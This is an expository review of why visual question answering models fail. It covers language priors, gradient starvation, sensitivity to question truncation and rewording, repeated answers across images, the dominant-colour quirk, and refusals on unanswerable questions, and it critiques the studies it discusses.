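For each validation example, one study took the combined image and question vector just before the classifier and computed its average distance to the k closest training vectors. Accuracy tended to fall as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.41 for CNN+LSTM and −0.42 for hierarchical co-attention. For MCB the correlation was −0.14 and not significant.

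They then measured how unfamiliar the correct answer was. They represented answers as word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together, and computed the distance between the correct answer and those of the k neighbours. This distance correlated more strongly with accuracy, at −0.62 for both CNN+LSTM and hierarchical co-attention and −0.47 for MCB.

A typical failure of the first kind is "What type of reception is being attended?", whose correct answer is "wedding". The closest training questions were about exercise equipment and desserts. The closest of all was 15.05 away, compared with an average of 8.74 for questions that CNN+LSTM answered correctly.

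In another example, the model was asked "What color are the safety cones?" about a picture of green cones, and it answered incorrectly. The training set contained nearly the same question several times, but always with orange cones. The model had trained on pictures of cones and on questions with the answer "green", but not on green cones. If every cone in the training data is orange, H(A|Q) is zero for questions about the colour of cones, so using the image cannot reduce the loss any further. The model could still have answered correctly by applying what it had learned about green from other objects. Agrawal and colleagues call this missing ability compositionality.

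The nearest training examples sometimes also reveal odd labels. When CNN+LSTM was asked "What breed of horse is this?" about a Clydesdale, it answered "black and white". The five nearest examples all had questions about the breed, kind or type of a horse, and all were labelled "brown". The annotators presumably did not know the breeds and gave the colour as their best guess, and the model learned to answer questions about breeds with colours.

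The correlations have some weaknesses as evidence. A correlation of −0.41 means that distance accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers also chose the k that gave the strongest correlation for each model: 50 for CNN+LSTM, 15 for hierarchical co-attention and 1 for MCB. The distances come from each model's own vectors, so MCB's weaker correlation could mean that it generalises better, as the researchers suggest, or that distance in its vectors is a poorer measure of familiarity.

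Distance from the training examples predicted 67.5% of the mistakes made by CNN+LSTM, 66.7% of those made by hierarchical co-attention and 55.08% of those made by MCB. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a model could use this distance to refuse questions too different from those it has trained on. These percentages count only the mistakes that the method catches, but a useful warning would also have to leave most correct answers unflagged. Distance from familiar answers predicted between 70% and 75% of mistakes, but computing it requires the correct answer, so it can explain a failure only afterwards.

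They end their paper by remarking that such behaviour is "in some sense 'correct'" given the models and the dataset. Models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy and is meant to capture the statistics of the data. If "yes" is correct for 98% of clock questions, a model that gives it a probability of 98% is doing what it was trained to do.

This defence is limited because the objective also rewards using the image whenever that lowers the loss, even by 0.14 bits. An ideal learner would always learn P(A|Q,V). If a real model does not, even though its image vector contains the answer, the cause must be how it learns.

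### Why networks learn the easier signal first

Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, argue that the language prior in VQA models is a case of class imbalance, in which classifiers neglect rare classes. After training an attention model called UpDn, they froze it, ran it on its training examples again and compared the losses of different mistakes. The loss was large when the model answered "4" and the correct answer was the common "2", but small when it answered "2" and the correct answer was the rarer "4". They conclude that late in training the model learns little from mistakes that favour common answers.

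They also found that during training, the gradients kept growing for the part of the model that processes the question but shrank for the final classifier. They attribute the language prior to the question part. However, they compared it only with the classifier, not with the part that processes the image, so the result does not show that the model learned from the question at the expense of the image. Their analysis also assumes that correctly answered examples have no loss, but under cross-entropy, a correct answer given a probability of 60% still has a loss of 0.74 bits.

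A more general explanation is gradient starvation, a term coined in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). That paper considers two features that each identify a class perfectly, but one appears in every example of the class and the other in only some. As the network learns the frequent feature, the gradient for the rare one shrinks, so the network learns the rare one more slowly.

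*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory for cross-entropy. Once one feature is enough to classify an example correctly, the example's gradient becomes small, which leaves little signal for learning other features. The paper illustrates this with two classes of points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, a small network used both coordinates. After a slight shift allowed a line to separate them by a narrow margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the architecture and applying several standard methods of preventing overfitting made no difference.

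The paper also proves that when a network's learning of two features of unequal strength is coupled, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model.

The clock questions come close to this situation. A model can answer 98% of them correctly from the opening words alone, so only the small gradients calculated earlier remain for learning from the image. For counting questions, the answer "2" is wrong 61% of the time, so large gradients remain. Gradient starvation is therefore a poor explanation for the failure to count, and missing information in the image vector is a better one.

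In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network with two or more kinds of input, or modalities, comes to rely on whichever one it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. They measure this by comparing accuracy with and without information from one modality. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the depth video accounted for 63% of the colour branch's accuracy, while the colour video accounted for only 1% of the depth branch's accuracy.

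In their clearest experiment, Wu and colleagues gave a network two pictures of the same handwritten digit, one grey and one coloured. In the training data, the colour was strongly correlated with the digit, much as the words "Is there a clock" are with "yes". In the test data, the correlation was weak. A network trained only on the grey pictures scored 99.14%, but one that received both scored 45.26%. When the researchers tracked how fast the network learned from each picture during training and boosted the slower one, the score rose to 91.01%. Because they changed the learning speeds and the score changed as a result, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that uneven learning speeds contributed to the low score.

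They did not test VQA models, though. The grey picture alone was enough to identify the digit, whereas VQA requires both the image and the question. In CNN+LSTM, the image network is trained beforehand and stays fixed, so any competition between the two inputs involves only the layers after it.

Which modality a network learns faster also varies between datasets. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) tested what each part of a jointly trained network had learned by fitting a simple classifier to that part's output. On UCF101, a dataset of videos of human actions, the part for ordinary video frames reached about 75% accuracy and the part for motion between frames about 48%. When the network combined the two with attention, the motion part reached only 7.72%. On VGG-Sound, where the inputs are video and audio, the video part reached about 15% and the audio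 part more than 40%.

Chance may also decide which input a network relies on. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that, in a simplified network that combines its inputs late, the random starting weights allow one modality's feature for a class to grow quickly while the network barely learns the other modalities' features. Wu and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They gave networks two identical inputs, and many of the networks still relied mainly on one, though neither copy had an advantage on average.

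In some cases, joint training also leaves the stronger modality poorly learned. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) describes a network with three image inputs, one of which had access to 99% of the data. A network trained on that input alone scored 74.4%, but the corresponding part of the joint network scored 2.6%. The paper suggests that the joint network fitted its training data before any of its parts had learned useful features.

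Some evidence suggests that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, even with only one kind of input. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports this order of learning in language models, and cites earlier work in which such models at first behaved like tables of word and word-pair frequencies. By analogy, a VQA model would first learn the most common answers overall, then the most common answers for each question prefix, and only later how the answer depends on the image. None of these experiments tested this by tracking a VQA model through training.

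It is also uncertain how much the mathematical results apply to such models. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found, in experiments with pairs of images, that how well a deep network combines its inputs depends on early training. It warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks do not carry over to deep ones. The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* relies on very wide networks, although the paper's experiments use ordinary ones.

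*Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting if the training and test data share the same dominant feature. VQA-1.0's test questions came from the same workers, instructions and photographs as its training questions, so a model that learned to answer "yes" to clock questions would have been right about nearly all of them in the test as well.

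## Answering from the first words of the question

In VQA-1.0, the opening words of a question often narrow down the answer so much that the remaining words may hardly matter to a model. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in their 2016 analysis of model behaviour. They gave each model an image and a growing portion of the question, from no words to all of them, and compared its answer at each length with its answer to the full question.

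Given only the first half of the question, CNN+LSTM already produced its final answer for 40% of questions, hierarchical co-attention for 49% and MCB for 45%. Their accuracies were roughly 37%, 42% and 40%, or 68%, 74% and 67% of their accuracies with the full question. CNN+LSTM scored 24% when given no words of the question.

Agrawal and colleagues call answering from the first words of a question "jumping to conclusions," but more than half of the answers still changed as the model received the second half. Given an image and half the question, CNN+LSTM was only about as accurate as a program that doesn't use the image and gives the most common answer for each question type.

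In two of the researchers' examples, CNN+LSTM settled on an answer within the first three words of the question. Asked "How many different directions are the benches facing?", it answered "yes" after "How" and "2" after "How many", and then never changed its answer. Asked "Is there a tram to the west of where the people are?", it answered "outside" after the first word, "beach" after the second, and "yes" from the third on. The annotators' most common answers were "3" and "no", but enough annotators had answered "2" and "yes" for those answers to score 90% and 100%, and the researchers count both examples as correct.

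More words from the question did not always improve the model's answer. For "Where is the light fixture in the photo?", the model gave the correct answer, "bathroom", after the first word. As it received more words, its answer changed to "counter", then "on left", and finally "window".

On yes/no questions, hierarchical co-attention settled on its answers after the first few words, and its accuracy was already as high as with the full question. CNN+LSTM needed at least 35% of the question. Some agreement between answers to partial and full questions is expected by chance, since there are only two likely answers. If a model answered "yes" to 60% of half-questions and 60% of full ones, the answers would match 52% of the time even if they were unrelated.

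### Deleting words by part of speech

The same researchers also deleted all words of one part of speech at a time from the questions and counted how many answers stayed the same. Deleting wh-words, such as "what", "where" and "how", changed most of the answers. Deleting pronouns changed the fewest.

The order was different within each kind of question. On yes/no questions, both CNN+LSTM and hierarchical co-attention were most sensitive to adjectives, probably because many of these questions ask about a property, as in "Is the cup empty?". On number questions, CNN+LSTM was most sensitive to adjectives and hierarchical co-attention to wh-words. On all other questions, both were most sensitive to nouns.

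Deleting a question's nouns can remove words that indicate its type as well as its object. "Color", "sport" and "type" are nouns that often come second in a question. Deleting the nouns from "What color is the car?" removes both "color" and "car". The result for nouns therefore does not establish that the models used the later part of the question, where the object usually appears. Similarly, standard taggers label the "many" in "How many" as an adjective, which may explain CNN+LSTM's sensitivity to adjectives on number questions.

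*Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016), which hid words in questions to measure their effect on a VQA model's answers, also found that wh-words mattered most, followed by adjectives and nouns. It interprets this as evidence that the model had learned to focus on appropriate words. Understanding a question does require the wh-word, so relying on it is a fault only if the model ignores the words that identify the object the question is about.

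### What the image adds after each opening

In the paper that introduced VQA-1.0, Agrawal and colleagues used their simpler model, which is based on frequent words, to compare accuracy with and without the image for 21 question openings.

| Opening | Share of questions | Question only | Question and image | Change in points | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there" | 3.60% | 86.50% | 86.37% | −0.13 | 96.43% |
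| "Is the" | 10.16% | 70.76% | 69.87% | −0.89 | 95.67% |
| "How many" | 10.28% | 43.78% | 40.33% | −3.45 | 86.32% |
| "What brand" | 0.36% | 40.13% | 36.84% | −3.29 | 80.95% |
| "Where" | 2.90% | 16.21% | 23.49% | +7.28 | 43.56% |
| "What color" | 8.98% | 33.37% | 43.53% | +10.16 | 86.06% |
| "What is" | 13.84% | 23.57% | 34.28% | +10.71 | 73.68% |
| "What animal" | 0.53% | 23.12% | 59.70% | +36.58 | 92.51% |
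| "What sport" | 0.81% | 37.96% | 81.12% | +43.16 | 95.59% |

The image helped most with questions about sports and animals, but such questions are rare. Weighted by their share of all questions, those starting with "What sport" added only about 0.35 points to the overall score. Those starting with "What is" and "What color" together added about 2.4 points, roughly half of the model's total gain from the image.

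A third of all questions start with one of six openings that normally call for a yes or no ("Is the", "Is this", "Are", "Does", "Is there" and "Do"). For these openings, the image changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.6 points.

People scored about 10 points higher than the model on "Is there" questions and more than 40 points higher on "How many" questions, which shows that the image still provides useful information after these openings. When the researchers gave the model a human-written caption instead of the image, it scored 47.52% on "How many" questions, though on a different part of the data. This suggests that the model could make some use of information about numbers when given it in words.

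The comparison also shows why a model can settle on an answer halfway through the question and still depend heavily on the image. The words "What sport is" are enough to establish that the answer is a sport, and the image can show which one, so adding "being played?" changes nothing. After "Is there a", by contrast, the simpler model's answer was about as accurate without the image as with it. Both cases count as settling early in the truncation experiment.

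For the same reason, the finding that restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the image is weaker evidence than it may seem. An image alone does not show what kind of answer is wanted, so restoring the question would change many answers even in a model that used the image perfectly.

### When settling early is reasonable

English usually puts the question type first, so we can expect models to reach some answers before the question ends. Most VQA-1.0 questions have between four and ten words, and the first half often contains everything except the object. Since workers tended to ask about things they could see, the object is often easy to guess. A person who sees a photograph of a single red car and hears "What color is the" will probably say "red".

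One way to test whether models settle on an answer too early would be to show people the image and half the question. If their answers matched their answers to the full question 40% of the time, CNN+LSTM would be settling no earlier than the wording of the questions allows. A stricter control would use two questions about the same image that begin identically but have different correct answers, such as "What color is the woman's shirt?" and "What color is the woman's umbrella?". If a model gives both questions the same answer, and that answer is right for only one of them, it is probably making too little use of the later words. Agrawal and colleagues report neither control.

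In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the words that mattered least to a model's answer, stopping before the answer changed. This shortened the VQA questions to 2.30 words on average. "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow", with its confidence falling only from 0.827 to 0.819.

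The researchers then tested people on 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. People scored 76.11% on the full questions but only 40.60% on the shortened ones, which were designed to keep the model's answers the same.

This does not show that the model neglects the end of a question. In the flower example, the surviving word was the last one. The procedure also searches for the shortest question that preserves the answer, so it shows that a few words can be enough, but the model may still use the others when they are present. Feng and colleagues later trained the model to be uncertain about such fragments, but the average length of the shortened questions rose only to 2.87 words.

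### Which words get the credit

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured how much each word contributed to the answers of an attention model that scores 61.1% on VQA-1.0's validation set. Their method, integrated gradients, starts with an empty question and moves gradually to the real one, keeping the image the same. It adds up how strongly the probability of the model's answer responds to each word along the way:

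credit(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Here x is the real question in numerical form, x′ is the empty question, x(i) and x′(i) are their values for word i, and F is the probability of the answer. The credits add up to the change in this probability from the empty question to the real one.

Words such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing" received most of the credit, and nouns often received very little. When asked "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the model correctly answered "very". It also answered "very" when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

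Mudrakarta and colleagues then deleted every word except "color" from the validation questions, and the model kept more than 50% of its original accuracy. With no words at all, it kept 44.3%, which means it answered about 27% of the questions correctly. They conclude from the second result that the model relies largely on the image. But always answering "yes" scores slightly above 27% on the test data, so the model's answers to empty questions may reflect common answers more than what is in the picture.

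In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "copyrights" or "tweet". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This is better evidence of neglect than truncation, because the question was complete and still had its opening. But the researchers chose nouns that consistently received little credit, and the new questions usually had no correct answer, though the model still had to answer them. Naming another object in the same picture would have been a fairer test, since the correct answer would often have changed.

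The model was also easy to mislead with extra words at the start of a question. Adding "in not many words" lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, and adding "what is the answer to" lowered it to 31.7%. A third phrase, "in not a lot of words", had a similar effect, and all three attacks combined lowered accuracy to 19%. Phrases made of words that normally received little credit did less damage. "Tell me" lowered accuracy to 51.3%, and three such phrases combined lowered it to 46.9%. An unfamiliar opening therefore reduced accuracy by itself, but words such as "many" and "what" reduced it further.

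Mudrakarta and colleagues argue that their results explain the truncation experiment, because several of the words that receive the most credit come at the start of questions. On this account, a model settles on an answer early because those words come early, rather than because it gives more weight to the first positions.

### Changing the order

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* by separating each question's opening from the rest. They used several newer models and VQA v2.0, whose extra images make the language prior less useful. UpDn and MCAN use attention, and LXMERT was also pretrained on images and text. All the models in the table were trained on ordinary questions.

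| Model | Full question | Opening only | Remainder only | Parts swapped | Words shuffled | Words reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 45.09% | 31.73% | 25.90% | 33.26% | 32.73% | 27.75% |
| UpDn | 65.56% | 40.78% | 37.32% | 55.71% | 49.83% | 47.00% |
| LXMERT | 64.51% | 40.24% | 42.23% | 60.76% | 56.28% | 53.96% |
| MCAN | 68.65% | 39.17% | 39.87% | 64.80% | 59.17% | 57.88% |

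MCAN and UpDn used the later words of a question as well as the first few. Swapping the parts of a question turns "What color is the flower?" into "the flower what color is?", which should have ruined the models' answers if they used only the first few words. After the swap, MCAN still correctly answered 91.7% of the questions it had originally got right, and UpDn 79.7%. Both models also lost more than a third of their accuracy when they received only the opening.

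VQA models seem to be weak at using word order. When the words of each question were reversed, as in "flower the is color what?", MCAN kept 80.4% of its correct answers. People could probably work out many of these questions too. But reversing "Is the dog chasing the cat?" also swaps the positions of the two animals, and a model that largely ignores order could not determine which one was doing the chasing.

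Peng and colleagues conclude that the remainder of the question contributes more to bias than the opening. They treat a correct answer to an incomplete question as a sign of bias, but this is doubtful when the model is also given the image. Given "the flower" and a picture of a yellow flower, "yellow" may be a guess based on the image. Without the image, the opening gave better results than the remainder on VQA v2.0 (31.73% against 25.90%).

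Much of their case rests on VQA-CP v2, a version of the data where the common answers to each question type differ between training and testing. Every model they tested did better with the remainder of the question than with its opening. But this dataset is designed to make answers learned from openings fail, so the result does not show which part of the question creates more bias in ordinary data.

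They also trained models on reordered questions and tested them on normal ones. Training LXMERT on questions with their parts swapped raised its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 43.29% to 53.66%, while its accuracy on VQA v2.0 barely changed. They suggest that reordering prevents a model from learning the usual link between openings and answers. However, a question-only model trained on reversed questions also improved, from 41.01% to 66.02% on VQA-CP v2's yes/no questions, so a large gain on this test need not come from better use of the image.

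### Small changes to the wording

Models can be too sensitive to a question's form yet insensitive to its content. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) searched for simple rewordings that keep a question's meaning but turn correct answers into wrong ones. They tested a multiple-choice model trained on Visual7W, not VQA-1.0.

Four rules for rewording questions each made between 2.1% and 3.9% of correct answers wrong, and together they affected more than 10%. Replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun caused the most errors. The others changed "color" to "colour" and shortened phrases such as "Who is" to "Who's" and "Where is" to "Where's". The model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when the question used the British spelling.

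All four rules change words that usually come at or near the start of the question. The training questions began only with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so "Which" was an unfamiliar opening. When the researchers added reworded questions to the training data, the error rate on reworded versions of questions the model had answered correctly fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. Ordinary validation error rose from 44.4% to 45.7%, which they consider statistically insignificant. Such errors are easy to fix once someone has found the rewording that causes them, but training on four rewordings does not make a model use the rest of the question.

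### Vision-language models

Newer vision-language models also change their answers after harmless changes to the input. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tested paraphrases, translations and small changes to images, and found that a substantial share of answers changed under at least one of them. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which more capable models have since replaced.

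*Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) added descriptive details to 500 yes/no and number questions and 500 open-ended ones, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The added details did not consistently affect one group of questions more than the other. The study compared answers before and after each change with the same reference answer, so a model that ignored the added words would have looked stable. Testing whether a model neglects later words requires changes that alter the correct answer.

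The position of the whole question can also affect the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) kept the image and question the same but changed which came first. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 8.1 points lower on NaturalBench, a set of paired visual questions, when the question came before the image. With the question first, the older LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything and scored 50% on POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, compared with 87.1% when the question came last. These results show a strong effect of word placement, but they do not show whether the models neglect the last words of a question.

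*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the opening words of a question while keeping the request the same. It used pairs of images in which an edit changed the correct count, such as the number of an animal's legs. When the question began with "How many", Qwen-3B answered correctly for 138 of the unedited images, but gave the old number for 131 of these after the edit. With the wording "Count the legs of this animal", it did the same in 120 of 132 cases. The model therefore did not need the words "How many" to give the familiar answer.

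## Repeating one answer across images and answering from the dominant colour

Even when a VQA model processes the whole question, it may make poor use of the image. Sometimes it gives the same answer whatever the image shows, and sometimes it relies only on the general look of the scene, such as its most prominent colour.

Suppose a model is asked the colour of a red soda can, shown on a beach in one picture and on a lawn in another. If it answers "white" both times, it is repeating a default answer. If it answers "blue" for the beach and "green" for the lawn, it is using the image, but not the part that shows the can. Painting the can yellow would probably change none of these answers, but moving it from the beach to a desert might change "blue" to "brown".

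### One answer for many images

In their 2016 analysis of model behaviour, Agrawal and colleagues took the 263 validation-set questions that each appear with at least 25 images and measured how often a model repeated its answer across those images. CNN+LSTM gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of the questions. The share was 42% for hierarchical co-attention and 40% for MCB.

They call this behaviour "stubborn", but say they use such words only to describe their observations, not to claim that the models resemble people. They also suggest that attention reduces it, though the pattern varied with the kind of question. Hierarchical co-attention repeated its answers less than CNN+LSTM on number questions but more on yes/no questions.

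A model that answers only "yes" or "no" to a question must give one of those answers for at least half the images, so even a perfect model would reach the 50% threshold on yes/no questions. MCB reached it on 40% of the questions, so yes/no questions can make up at most about 40% of the 263. At least 16 of CNN+LSTM's 56 percentage points must therefore come from other questions, where a model doesn't have to give the same answer for half the images.

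Some repetition is also correct, as when a model always answers "snow" to "What covers the ground?". To find out how much is a fault, we would have to compare the model's repetition with how often the annotators' answers repeat across the same images.

Repeating an answer can also raise accuracy when that answer is sometimes wrong. For example, always answering "yes" to the clock questions would be more accurate than following a detector that is right 95% of the time.

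Agrawal and colleagues looked for this effect in the questions for which a model gave the same answer for 50% to 55% of the images. CNN+LSTM scored 56% on these questions, hierarchical co-attention 60% and MCB 73%, all above the models' averages on the whole validation set (54.13%, 57.02% and 60.36%). Agrawal and colleagues conclude that repeating an answer seems to be "statistically favorable".

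The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a yes/no question falls in the 50–55% range when the model divides its answers almost evenly between "yes" and "no", which is about as much variation as two answers allow. Models also score much higher on yes/no questions than on others, which could raise the average in this range even if repetition has no benefit. Questions that recur with 25 or more validation images are probably common in the training data too, so they may be easier. Accuracy on questions where a model gave one answer to nearly all the images would be better evidence.

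### How the scene's colour can decide the answer

A model can answer with the dominant colour if it uses the question to narrow the possible answers to colours and then uses a coarse description of the image to pick one.

Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, provide evidence that the question alone is usually enough to narrow the possible answers to plausible ones. Their question-only model answered only about 43% of VQA v2.0's validation questions correctly, but they judged 88% of its answers to 200 random questions plausible. For example, when asked what kind of bird was on a branch, it answered "owl", though the bird was a sparrow.

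How the image selects among the remaining candidates follows from Bayes' rule. If F is the image vector that the classifier receives, the probability of an answer A is proportional to

P(A|Q) × P(F|A,Q).

In an invented example, a question asks about the colour of a soda can, and the language prior gives "white" a probability of 0.30 and "red" and "blue" 0.15 each. The can is red but small, and F mostly reflects the sea behind it. If this F is six times as likely when the answer is "blue" as when it is "white" or "red", multiplying each prior by the relative likelihood of F gives 0.90 for "blue", 0.30 for "white" and 0.15 for "red", so the model answers "blue". If F were only one and a half times as likely, "blue" would drop to 0.225 and the model would answer "white". The same model can therefore answer with the dominant colour for one picture and with its default for another.

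Training could teach a model to associate blue scenes with the answer "blue" because many colour questions are probably about large things, such as the sky, a wall or a bus, whose colours are prominent in the picture. Relying on the scene's colour would then lower the average loss, even though it fails for small objects.

### The montages

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use four montages to illustrate the quirks of the hierarchical co-attention model, which they also used to study whether people can learn to predict a model's answers. Each montage shows several pictures for which the model gave the same answer to the same question.

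In one montage, the model answered "blue" to "What color is the grass?", even for pictures without grass. The answer matched one of the dominant colours in the picture. In another, the model answered "eating" to "What are the people doing?", even when nobody was there. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe eating as something people could plausibly do in the scene if they were present. The other two montages show the answer "4" to "How many people are there?" and "fire hydrant" to "What is the man holding?".

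The model usually answers "2" to counting questions, so something in these pictures evidently changed its answer to "4". Chandrasekaran and colleagues think the model is bad at detailed counting and relies on coarse signals from the layout of the scene. By contrast, they report that it often answers "no" to "Is it raining?" regardless of the image.

These papers report the dominant-colour quirk and give examples, but they don't measure how often it occurs. They say only that the model "may" respond with the scene's most dominant colour when asked about a small object. The longer version of their study, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in 2017, calls the quirk "clearly evident" from the distribution of the model's answers across diverse images and cites a 2016 analysis by Agrawal and colleagues. But that analysis measured how often answers repeat, not how often they match the dominant colour.

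The montages cannot give the missing rate because they group pictures by the model's answer. They show that pictures that got the answer "blue" have something in common, but not how many other pictures with a lot of blue got a different answer.

To test for this bias directly, researchers could ask a model the colour of small objects and measure how often its wrong answers match the colour that covers most of the picture. They would need to compare this rate with the one expected by chance, since "white" is both a common answer and a common background colour. They would also need to exclude cases where the model gives a familiar object's usual colour instead of the visible one, which is a different failure.

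### Errors on colour, shape and counting

Jabri and colleagues came closer to a measurement in their error analysis. They divided some of Visual7W's multiple-choice test questions by the skill required and compared their model with a version that received no image.

| Kind of question | Approximate number | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 5,200 | 52% | 57% |
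| Counting | 5,000 | 55% | 56% |
| Relative position | 1,500 | 50% | 55% |
| Actions | 1,200 | 63% | 77% |
| "Why" | 2,600 | 64% | 68% |

The image helped most with questions about actions, probably because the general look of a scene is often enough to tell what someone is doing. A version of the model that was given the image and the candidate answers, but not the question, scored 75% on action questions.

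Jabri and colleagues report that, when asked about colour, their model tended to choose the most salient colour and miss the colours of small objects, which many of the questions were about. This is close to the soda-can example, although the most salient colour may not cover the largest area. They blame using a single set of features for the whole image. They too illustrate the tendency with examples, so the five-point gain measures how little the image helped, not how often the model chose the salient colour.

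On questions about the shape of a sign, the model answered "circle", "round" or "octagon". On counting questions, the model gained only one point from the image and strongly favoured "none", "one" and "two". It therefore seems to have used the image a little for colours and hardly at all for counting.

The image networks may contribute to the problem with colours. Manjunatha and colleagues point out that ResNet, the image network in their model, learns to be somewhat insensitive to colour. This makes sense for a network trained to name objects, since a red car and a blue car are both cars. Jabri and colleagues' best model also used a ResNet, so it may have struggled partly because the image vector contained little information about the colours of particular objects.

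Newer models do not necessarily have the same quirk. An experiment from October 2026 tested the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B on pictures of objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. After fine-tuning on 800 examples, the model gave the correct number of blocks of every colour for 68.6% of the objects. When asked which colours were most common, however, it was right only 35.0% of the time from the images, compared with 74.2% when given its own counts as text. Even for objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it identified the most common colours from the images only 40.8% of the time.

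A 2016-era model with the dominant-colour quirk picks up the overall colour of a scene but misses the details, whereas Qwen3.5-27B could often recover the details but still failed to name the dominant colour. The tasks are not equivalent, because the most common colour in an object with 15 blocks and up to 12 colours may lead by a single block, which is harder to see than the blue of a beach scene. The experiment does not rule out that current models sometimes answer from a picture's dominant colour, but their colour errors can also have a different cause.

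### Questions that do not fit the image

Most questions in VQA-1.0 fit only a minority of its pictures, so asking about grass in a picture without grass is less contrived than it may seem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Ray and colleagues that in about 79% of random question-image pairs, the question is irrelevant to the image.

The model had no way to reject such questions, and training did not reward it for checking whether the object was there. Almost every training picture for "What are the people doing?" showed people, so detecting them did not help predict the answer. Detecting food on a table did help, because it made "eating" more likely than "surfing". A picture of a laid table without people still contained that cue for "eating".

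How a model answers irrelevant questions does not establish how it answers relevant ones. A model asked the colour of the grass in an image without any has to answer from the question or the rest of the scene, but it might still use the grass when there is some.

Vision-language models answer in free text, so they can reject a question. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models do this, using 300 pictures of things that do not exist: surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional or mythological characters. For each picture, the researchers wrote five questions they considered impossible to answer, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running.

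Each model received the questions once with four incorrect answer options and once without options. Both times, the instructions were to return the number 5 if the answer was uncertain. The table gives the lowest and highest share of these refusals across the three groups of pictures.

| Model | Refusals with answer options | Refusals without options |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0–4% | 95–98% |
| GPT-4o | 48–74% | 69–93% |
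| GPT-4.1 | 14–34% | 50–81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29% | 47–70% |

All four models refused far more often without the answer options. Listing candidate answers evidently makes a model more likely to choose one, even when it can also refuse. The 2016-era models could only choose from such a list.

LLaVA's high refusal rate is misleading. Saadat and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 answerable questions from VQA v2.0, without options, and LLaVA refused about 97% of those too. When given options, it mostly chose the first. It was apparently not following the instructions, and this is another case of a model repeating one answer whatever the image shows. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only about 15% of the answerable questions, so its refusals depended much more on the question.

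PaliGemma, another model in the study, replied to 245 of about 500 questions with a stock sentence saying it was not trained to answer them. A model can therefore refuse a question without detecting anything wrong with it.

The number of refusals can also understate what a model detected, because models sometimes chose an answer and then justified it by writing that the question's premise was nonsensical. Some of the questions are also arguably answerable, since "fuel" is a reasonable guess for what a mechanical horse consumes. The horse is in the picture, unlike the missing grass, so *VisionTrap* tests whether models recognise that a fact is unavailable, which is harder than noticing that an object is absent.

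### Searching for shortcuts that combine words and objects

The montages depend on someone noticing a pattern. Manjunatha and colleagues searched automatically for patterns in an attention model's answers to more than 200,000 validation questions from VQA v2.0.

For each question, they recorded its words, the model's answer and the part of the image that received the most attention. To make image regions countable, they had sorted 300,000 pieces of COCO pictures into 1,250 groups of similar appearance, such as giraffes or people eating. They cropped the smallest box that contained 30% of the model's attention and assigned it to the nearest group. A standard algorithm then searched for combinations of words and image groups that often occurred with a particular answer.

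When a question contained "what", "time" and "day", the model tended to answer "afternoon" if its attention was on a bright sky and "night" if on a dark one. It tended to answer questions about brands with "Wilson" for tennis pictures and "Dell" for laptops. In these cases, the model uses the question to determine the kind of answer and a coarse feature of the scene to choose a specific one, as in the explanation of the dominant-colour quirk.

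Some rules for "why" questions did not depend on the image. When a question contained "why" and "helmet", the model answered "safety" 77% of the time. The rules for counting questions combined words with objects in the picture. The model usually answered "100" when asked how many spots a giraffe had or how many stripes a zebra had. It tended to answer "4" when asked about the burners on a stove, although some of those questions asked how many were turned on.

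These rules describe associations and do not prove what caused an answer. Many are also imprecise, such as the rule for burners, which predicted the model's answer only 38% of the time. Rules about colour were difficult to find because the image groups came from a ResNet, so the method could not test the dominant-colour quirk.

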